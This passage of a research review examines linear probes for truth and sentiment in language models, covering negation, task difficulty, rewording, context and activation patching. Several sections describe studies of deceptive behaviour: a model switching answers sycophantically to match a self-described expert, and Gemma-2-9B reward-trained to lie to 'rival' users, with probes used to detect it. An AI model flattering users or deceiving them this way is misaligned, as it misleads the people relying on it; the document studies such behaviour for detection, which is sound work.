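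Vicidomini's inverted probe is a similar case. He chose layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B using only affirmative statements, and the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415 there. If the two directions are equally long, $\|t_P\|^2$ is about 2.4 times $\|t_G\|^2$, so a layer that suits affirmative statements can still be too early for negated ones. The layer did contain information about the truth of negated statements, since $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.954 on them.

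The balance also determines which direction an unsupervised method finds. At layer 15 of the same model, the main direction of the differences between true and false statements of mixed polarity had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. In the PCA by Bürger and colleagues, by contrast, the first component was $t_G$. Treating the largest component as "truth" could therefore give a direction that is wrong about every negated statement.

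A model with a well-developed $t_G$ can still answer incorrectly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with versions further trained as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and the further training fixed this. *How Language Models Process Negation* also attributes failures on negation to other mechanisms in later layers that overshadow the negation processing.

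### From one fact to three operations

"Not" adds one step to the retrieval of a fact. Poulis and colleagues extended this idea to nine tasks, each a set of true and false statements that require more or fewer steps to check. In the arithmetic tasks, false answers are off by between 1 and 10. They fitted a probe for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Example (some shortened) | Layers where truth becomes decodable | Variance along the truth direction, layer 25 |
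|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle | 3.3% |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late | 1.1% |
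| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Late | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late | 0.5% |

Probes on single operations worked well at layer 25, where truth accounted for only 1% of the variance, so a small share doesn't by itself mean that truth is hard to decode. For two or more operations, true and false statements overlapped increasingly.

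Counting over two cities behaves like the retrieval tasks, probably because the model can check both cities without counting. The AUROC was about 1 for two cities and about 0.8 for five, with most of the drop at the third city. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list.

Transfer between tasks follows the same boundary. At layer 25, the probe for single facts worked on negated facts, pairs of facts and the two-city count, but poorly on the longer counts. Training on a harder task didn't fix this. The two-city probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that task. The two-operation probe stayed below 0.65 on three operations.

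Yet the probe for single operations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three retrieval tasks, so a direction fitted to sums like "37 + 15 = 52" worked better on statements about cities than on longer sums. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, that average means the probe scored at least about 0.87 on negated facts. Truth and text probability are negatively correlated for negated facts, so the probe can't simply be tracking probability. This is some of the better evidence that a truth direction can span very different subjects.

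The reason the direction fails on harder tasks is less clear. Poulis and colleagues point to the need to track intermediate results, but they didn't test whether the model can answer these questions, and a model that can't do the sum has no truth value to represent. Vicidomini recommends checking this first, since the geometry of a task a model can't perform is mostly noise. The harder statements are also longer, and probes that only used the last token would miss anything the model stores at other tokens.

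### Asking the model to judge

In these tests, each statement appeared on its own. Poulis and colleagues also placed statements between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and fitted new probes at the final colon. For the three retrieval tasks, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Probes fitted with differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other.

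Low cosine similarity between logistic regression probes can be misleading, so the transfer results are more informative. Probes fitted to bare statements performed worse on prompts that included the question. Performance on single facts and negated facts dropped sharply, but only at certain layers. It dropped consistently on the counting tasks, and dropped less for the arithmetic probes.

A full stop after "Answer" gave nearly the same directions as a colon, so punctuation doesn't explain the shift. With the question but no "Answer" before the statement, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. The shift may therefore depend on reading the hidden state where the model is preparing a reply. Replacing the question with the nonsense line "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions, though by less.

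Only a request to judge the statement improved transfer. The single-operation probe's average on the retrieval tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. Transfer to the longer counts showed no comparable improvement. The difficulty boundary also appeared in Llama-3.2-3B and two Gemma 2 models, but in Gemma the request mainly helped the counting probes transfer to retrieval. Poulis and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

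### How much of truth fits one direction

With polarity and difficulty held fixed, a single direction may still miss part of what a model represents. Vicidomini extended his comparison of one direction with a full probe from Qwen2.5-1.5B to all 14 of his models, using 250 CounterFact pairs and each model's best layer. These are the results for four model families:

| Model | Facts completed | One direction | Full probe | Gap |
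|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
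| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

One direction captures most of what the full probe finds in Qwen and noticeably less in Llama and Granite. Vicidomini argues that the gap between the two shrinks within each family as factual knowledge increases. His figures support this only weakly. In Granite the gap grows slightly with knowledge, and in Gemma the instruction-tuned version completes fewer facts but has almost no gap. Most of the other differences are close to the sampling error of about 0.022 that he gives for a single AUROC.

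A gap can also be small because there is little signal for a probe to find. OLMo-2-1B has a gap of 0.028, and its full probe reaches only 0.644.

The single direction also weakens soon after the layer where it works best. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.712 over the three layers after the peak, even when Vicidomini refitted it. Zeroing the MLP outputs in those layers raised the AUROC to 0.815, while zeroing the attention outputs left it at 0.708. Removing the MLP outputs helped in all nine models he tested this way, which suggests that the MLPs overwrite part of the truth signal soon after it peaks.

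## How truth directions change with the kind of truth, the wording and the context

The statements in most of these experiments were plain claims of fact, and nothing in the prompts encouraged the model to lie. A truth probe would be much more useful if it also worked on logic, fiction and moral judgements, on misspelt text, and on false answers that tell a user what they want to hear. Some researchers have reported truth directions that transfer widely, while others have reported directions that barely transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right because a model has many truth directions, ranging from some that work for every kind of truth to others that work for only one.

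### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

To test this, they built balanced sets of examples for five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
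| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": this is not wrong. | "I told the jury the correct information": this is wrong. |

They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then asked again with a user who claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. They counted the new answer as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's, which happened on 8.5% of the questions. Comparing the new answer with the model's original one, rather than with the correct one, separates dishonesty from ignorance.

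In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies.

The probes were logistic regressions fitted at layer 33 to hidden states averaged over the model's reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

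The score of 0.55 means something different for each kind of lying. For sycophantic lies, it means that the probes hardly detect them. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, because every true statement is labelled "lie", and a probe that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the probes tracked neither. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranked true statements below false ones.

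### A better measure of similarity between probes

Ordinary cosine similarity did not explain which probes transfer. It was close to zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, which transfer almost perfectly, and sycophancy and definitional truth, which do not. Ying and colleagues replaced it with the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

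where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. These hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variation lies in fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on its scores, yet they count fully in the ordinary cosine.

Suppose two probes are $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$. Their ordinary cosine is $-99/101$, or −0.98, so they look like opposites. If the hidden states have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the second, with no covariance, then

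$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{1 - 100 \cdot 0.0001}{1 + 100 \cdot 0.0001} = \frac{0.99}{1.01} \approx 0.98.$$

The two probes give almost the same scores on this data.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this for future work, but part of the explanation follows from the formula. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If probe B was fitted to the test domain and ranks the test examples almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will usually rank them well too.

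This makes the 0.98 less surprising. The measure is also of limited use for predicting transfer, because computing it requires a probe for the test domain, and anyone with the labels to fit that probe could measure transfer directly. It is mainly useful for correcting a mistaken inference from low cosines. Yao and colleagues' objection that cosines depend on the choice of coordinates doesn't apply to it, because a change of coordinates alters the covariance matrix in a way that cancels the change in the probes.

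### What transfer and joint training can show

Ying and colleagues reject the inference, made in several earlier studies, that failed transfer is evidence that a model has separate notions of truth, because a probe trained on one domain can mix general and specific directions. For example, a probe fitted to affirmative statements can invert on negated ones even when $t_G$ works on both, because the training data did not pick out the general direction.

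The success of a jointly trained probe is just as easy to overinterpret, because the probe can classify both domains correctly even when the model has no feature common to them. Suppose true and false definitional statements are at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, while honest and sycophantic answers are at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A probe trained on either domain gives every example in the other a score of 0. Training on both yields the direction $(1, 1)$, which classifies all four points correctly.

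Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what they encode, so they would count $(1, 1)$ as a general direction. They also suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones. Joint training does not give enough evidence for a general truth direction in the stronger sense of a single feature that the model computes and uses for every kind of truth.

They looked for that evidence by erasing directions. In one experiment, they fitted a probe to all domains, removed the part of each hidden state along the probe's direction, and fitted another probe to what remained. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a benchmark about insider trading, with the other domains in between. Later directions also worked across domains. After removing these and several directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they fitted a separate probe to each domain.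 Most of the new directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the linearly decodable information about one kind of truth and refitted all the probes. The probe for the erased kind fell to chance, as expected. The others remained almost perfect on their own kind but now transferred to some domains and failed on others. From these patterns, Ying and colleagues estimate that most of the structure is in directions shared by three to six domains.

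The selective failures are the more informative part of this result. The erasure method, LEACE, removes only one dimension because truth has only two values. Another kind of truth can survive the erasure if its direction is even slightly different, so its survival does not show that the model represents the two kinds very differently.

### Steering and the effect of further training

Finding a direction by erasure does not show that the model uses it, so Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer exceeded that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

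These effects were tiny, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and almost absent when it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. Steering therefore reinforced correct answers that were already more likely and did not correct the model's mistakes.

The comparison also confounds a direction's generality with its relevance to the test questions. Many of the specific directions came from factual statements, which closely resemble those questions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The sycophancy direction, which is also specific, did more harm than the general one. I think a fairer test would steer with each specific direction on its own domain and with the general direction on every domain.

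Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models further trained from them. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the chat version. In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar change only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

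Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That is possible, but the comparison cannot show that the change in geometry causes the sycophancy, because further training also changes many other things.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

Rewording a statement can make it harder for a probe to classify, even when the meaning stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and on three question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, translated the text into French and Spanish, negated it, or rearranged it into the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still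 have").

Unlike most studies of transfer, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a low score can't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. They measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to a text's tokens, and fitted a line to the probes' AUROC against perplexity.

On the original true and false statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 0.96 or higher. The slope of the line was about −0.45 for both linear and non-linear probes. It was −0.64 when Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether a statement was correct. These are the slopes for non-linear probes on some of the instruction-tuned models, with standard errors:

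| Model | True and false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo-7B | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1. The slopes are therefore useful for comparing models but do not translate directly into lost points of AUROC.

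Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade consistently across models. The table supports this for Llama and OLMo but hardly for Gemma. A flat slope can also be misleading when a model has little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B started at an accuracy of only 0.59, so they left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

The probes performed better at first on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but their performance declined about as fast as on the full set. Translation reduced the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, at least as measured by perplexity, cannot fully explain the decline. Negation had almost no effect on probes trained on negated text, which supports the view that earlier failures on negated statements came from the fitted probes.

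It is less certain that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. Five random character changes in "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" could make "Indium" unrecognisable, so that the model could not identify which fact to check. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original text and used the same layer for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to process misspelt or rearranged text, the text's truth value might be represented only after the layer they probed.

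### Premises and added context

Context can also change which statements a model should accept. "The children are wet" is hard to judge by itself but likely to be true if the preceding sentence describes children playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to such premises. They fitted probes to Llama-2 7B and 13B and two versions of OLMo-7B, using CCS, a variant of CCS, difference in means and logistic regression.

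Their basic measure is the *premise effect*, the probability a probe assigns to a hypothesis after the premise minus the probability it assigns without it. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the premise effect is 0.3. They also replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should change the probability. If an unrelated sentence moves it from 0.5 to 0.56, the error is 0.06 divided by 0.3, or 0.2. Dividing by the premise effect keeps a probe from looking consistent just because it responds weakly to everything.

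A model can reasonably respond to a negated premise in two ways. It might treat the text as true, in which case denying that children are playing in water should make "The children are wet" less likely or leave its probability unchanged. Or it might rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, in which case affirming or denying the premise in the text should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues score both kinds of consistency, and no probe that responds to premises can score perfectly on both.

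The probes' outputs generally changed in response to relevant premises, but often changed in response to irrelevant ones too. The type of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. In a causal test, moving a premise's hidden state along the truth direction changed the hypothesis's position along the same direction. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws conclusions from earlier text, though it may also use other information.

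In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context changes the truth direction. They told four models to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage. In each case they subtracted the hidden state for the false reply from the one for the true reply, then measured the angle between the vector with the passage and the vector without it. The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, they were most similar around layer 15.

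Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradictory passage produced an angle 22 degrees larger than random characters did. For an agreeing passage the difference was 2 degrees.

The trouble is that these measurements do not depend on which statements are true. Let $s$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The supporting reply is the true one if $s = 1$ and the refuting reply is the true one if $s = -1$, so the vectors without and with the passage are

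$$v = s\,(a_{\text{support}} - a_{\text{refute}}), \qquad v' = s\,(a'_{\text{support}} - a'_{\text{refute}}).$$

The dot product of the two vectors contains $s^2$, which is always 1, and their lengths don't depend on $s$, so shuffling the truth labels would leave every angle and relative length unchanged. The experiment shows how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it, but it isn't evidence about a truth direction.

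### Conversations that reverse the direction

The same distinction between truth and instructed behaviour matters in longer conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded the hidden states at both "Yes" and "No". They used logistic regression to fit a direction for factual answers, then measured a *margin*, the score of the factual answer minus that of the non-factual one, summed over all questions. In this example the factual answer is "No", so if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5.

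The model was first told that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers. After a few exchanges, the margin on new questions became negative. The direction apparently tracked the answer the prompt called for, which in an ordinary conversation is also the true one. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day prompts, labeled by the facts, to the training data. They wanted a direction that would still separate true from false statements under the opposite-day instruction. They tested it on two conversations, replayed to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god.

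The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions about science and the model's identity, but became negative on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A new conversation with Gemma itself about consciousness had a similar effect, so the change does not depend on another model's words. Framing the text more clearly as a science-fiction story made the effect much weaker. In a scripted debate between two models, the margin swung back and forth as the sides took turns. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

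Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations follow the role the conversation gives it. This fits the contrast between general and related questions, because a character who claims to be conscious has no reason to get the physics of sound wrong. It is less clear that the representation of *truth* has reversed. Training on opposite-day prompts rules out a direction that only follows the opposite-day instruction, but a direction that passes this test could still follow the role in other conversations. The correct answer to the qualia question is also disputed, so the chakra conversation, whose claims are less ambiguous, is better evidence.

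### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this ambiguity in a small game. The system prompt gives the value of an "access flag", either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answer depends on both the flag and the user:

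| Actual value of the flag | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the ally column, the prescribed answer always equals the flag. Fitting a "truth probe" to ally trials therefore uses the same hidden states and labels as fitting a "prescribed-answer probe". Both fits produce the same probe, and the training data cannot determine which name is right.

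In the rival column, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the flag. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the flag is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. The flag-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the flag-0 trials are the positive ones, and they score higher in the other three pairs, which gives 0.75. With ties counted as half, every pair counts towards one of the two scores, so on rival trials

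$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

A truth probe that scores far below chance on a deceptive model is therefore a good detector of the prescribed answer. Such a score doesn't show that the model's representation of the truth is hidden or gone.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every rival trial tested. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 to separate the answer from the token that expresses it. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial to predict the actual flag scored 1.000.

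The probes trained on both had about twice as many examples, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to separating the labels. The result does show that the flag was still linearly decodable. A linear readout of only the prescribed answer and the user's role could not have recovered it, because the flag depends on how the two combine. Jayabahu points out that negation has the same structure, with polarity in place of the user's role. Inversion is not inevitable, however, since the ally probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that learned to give rivals a constant answer.

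The labels still determine what "truth" means for a probe. Jayabahu labels rival trials by the fact, while Ying and colleagues label their expectation-inverted data by what the user expects. Training on mixed data gives a very accurate probe in both cases. This accuracy shows that the hidden states contain enough information to recover the chosen label, but not that the model treats that label as the truth.

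In this game, the prompt also states the flag, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, while a stated flag was decodable by layer 4. The delay makes simple copying unlikely. But the model answered only about half of the rival trials falsely in this version, so this version does not fully replicate the main result.

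The better truth probe was less effective at changing behaviour. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to deceive rivals, it changed the rate of truthful answers less than the ally-trained direction did.

Fitting a new probe for each prompt or model can introduce a further error into comparisons between them. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new ally probe for each. The truth scores of these probes on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under another version and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For one version, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Most of the apparent change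 therefore came from refitting the probe. Ying and colleagues also fitted separate probes to the base and chat models, so the drop they found from 0.74 to 0.62 could be partly due to the probes learning different directions.

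## The sentiment direction and where a sentence's sentiment is stored

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that a language model had stored sentiment in a single number. Their model was a recurrent network that read text one character at a time and updated a hidden state of 4,096 numbers after each one. They trained it to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

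Radford and colleagues then fitted logistic regression to the hidden states of labelled reviews, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and one of the 4,096 numbers stood out. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this number alone was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. When they held the number at 1, the model generated positive reviews of products such as hammocks and fitted trousers. At −1, it generated complaints about broken products, though some also contained praise.

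A single unit of this kind is a concept direction that happens to lie along one coordinate axis. Nothing about a transformer's residual stream particularly favors aligning concepts with single coordinates, and the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Pythia are spread over many coordinates.

### Five directions from one template

Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions to invented reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative. They computed the directions from the hidden states at the adjective, using difference in means, logistic regression, PCA, k-means and DAS, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output.

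In GPT-2 small's first layer, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 (between k-means and DAS) to 0.99 (between logistic regression and difference in means). Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of the same direction. The cosines are far higher than chance would produce, but a cosine of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. All the methods also used the same few dozen adjectives, inserted into the same sentence, so little besides sentiment varied.

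The directions did work on other text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores from a large sample of web text. They then asked GPT-4 whether each token was positive or negative in context. The sign of the score agreed with GPT-4 for 78% of these tokens using the k-means direction and 89% using the logistic regression direction. Most tokens with intermediate scores were neutral.

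Tigges and colleagues also tested 27 negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small, the score at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. By the later layers, the direction reflects the word's meaning in its sentence and not only its usual connotation.

The k-means direction classified unseen adjectives almost perfectly in nearly every layer. It was less accurate on sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", where it transferred best from the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, its accuracy on these sentences was 50% at layer 0, 84% at layer 6 and 32% at layer 12. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, it was 50% at layer 0, 95% at layer 11 and 50% at layer 24.

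### Patching one direction

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the component along it between a positive and a negative text in Pythia-1.4b. They did this for new template reviews and for 460 pairs of phrases from the SST film reviews. The members of each pair had the same number of tokens, and the model had classified both correctly. These are the results at each method's best layer:

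| Method | Template: shift in score | Template: answers reversed | SST: shift in score | SST: answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

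The shift in score is the change in the gap between positive and negative answer words. A shift of 100% means the patched model separates them as it would on the other text. Patching along the k-means direction, which was found without labels, reversed the answer on SST about 25 times as often as patching along a random direction. This is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions when it classifies real reviews.

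The advantage of DAS is harder to interpret, but overfitting to the template doesn't explain it. DAS was the only method trained to change the output, so it might have learned peculiarities of the template, yet it kept a larger share of its effect on SST than the other methods did. Its effect fell from 100% to 53.5%, while the effect of difference in means, for example, fell from 81.8% to 17.4%.

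A different concern is that the 109.8% shift from patching one direction is larger than the shift from patching the whole hidden state that contains it would be. Tigges and colleagues' code patches the direction at every position of a layer. If one copied the entire hidden state at every position instead, all later layers would receive exactly what they receive on the other text, so the shift would be exactly 100%.

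Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden states at one position, and let $w$ be the direction in which the score rises fastest. Copying the whole state changes the score by approximately $w \cdot \Delta$, and copying only the part along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

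Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the score by 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ is $d = (0.92, 0.38)$, and copying only along $d$ changes the score by 1.21. This change is larger because copying along $d$ also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which was the same for both texts. Copying along the direction perpendicular to $d$ moves the second coordinate back by the same amount and changes the score by −0.21, so the two changes sum to 1.

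The larger effect thus comes from a change that the text never causes. In the extreme case, $w = (0, 1)$, the difference between the texts has no effect on the score, yet patching the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ changes the score by 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) describes this illusion and suggests checking for it by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. If the original effect came from the illusion, it should largely disappear.

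Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the template experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a version of DAS trained to raise the probability of the target word. At the last hidden state before the output, the direction DAS found moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state had 9% of the effect of changing the text, while patching the DAS direction had 86%. Most of the difference arose because patching the DAS direction made later attention heads read more from the verb, and the difference nearly vanished when they held the attention patterns fixed. The DAS result alone would therefore lead readers to overestimate how much the model relies on the verb at that layer.

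The excess depends mostly on the training objective. Tigges and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the difference between the scores of positive and negative words, which always rewards a larger effect. A version trained to match the whole-state effect came within 4.4% of it at the last hidden state on the sentiment templates. Part of DAS's lead on SST may therefore come from the original objective rather than from a more accurate sentiment direction.

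Difference in means doesn't have this incentive, so its 27.5% on SST is a more cautious estimate of how much of the effect comes from one direction. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the hidden state add up to the effect of the whole state, so roughly 70% would come from the rest of it. The 27.5% may underestimate the sentiment direction's share, because Tigges and colleagues fitted the direction to adjectives in a template rather than to film reviews.

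### How sentiment reaches later words

The model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, but the words that express sentiment, such as "horrible" and "hated", come earlier. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found nine attention heads that mattered for the template reviews, and some of them attended directly to these words from the last token.

Other heads acted indirectly. Two heads in layer 7 read the adjective and the verb and wrote sentiment information at the second "movie", in "This movie is". At the last token, one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 then read that information from "movie". Tigges and colleagues call this the *summarisation motif*, in which the model gathers the sentiment of earlier words at a token that has no sentiment of its own, and later layers read it from there.

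The indirect route was fairly weak in GPT-2 small. Patching the contributions of the two layer-7 heads to the heads that read "movie" changed the score by 7% and 4%. The sentiment direction had a larger effect. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb reduced the score difference by 75%, and patching it only along the sentiment direction reduced it by 54.8%.

Summaries are more useful in a task with two people. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b stories about two people with opposite tastes. One story begins "John hates parties," and adds that he avoids them, while Mary loves parties and goes whenever she can. Both are then invited to a gala, and the text ends at "John feels very". Tigges and colleagues compared the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. To answer correctly, the model has to use John's preference and ignore Mary's. Several heads read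 mainly from the comma after "John hates parties" and wrote to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads used those tokens to produce the answer.

To compare the comma with the words before it, Tigges and colleagues reversed the preferences in a second story and copied over the information that attention heads read from selected tokens. They held the attention patterns fixed so that attention couldn't shift away from the comma. Copying the phrases together with their commas reduced the score difference by 75%. Copying only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%. In these stories, later tokens therefore got about as much of the sentiment from the commas as from the words "hates parties".

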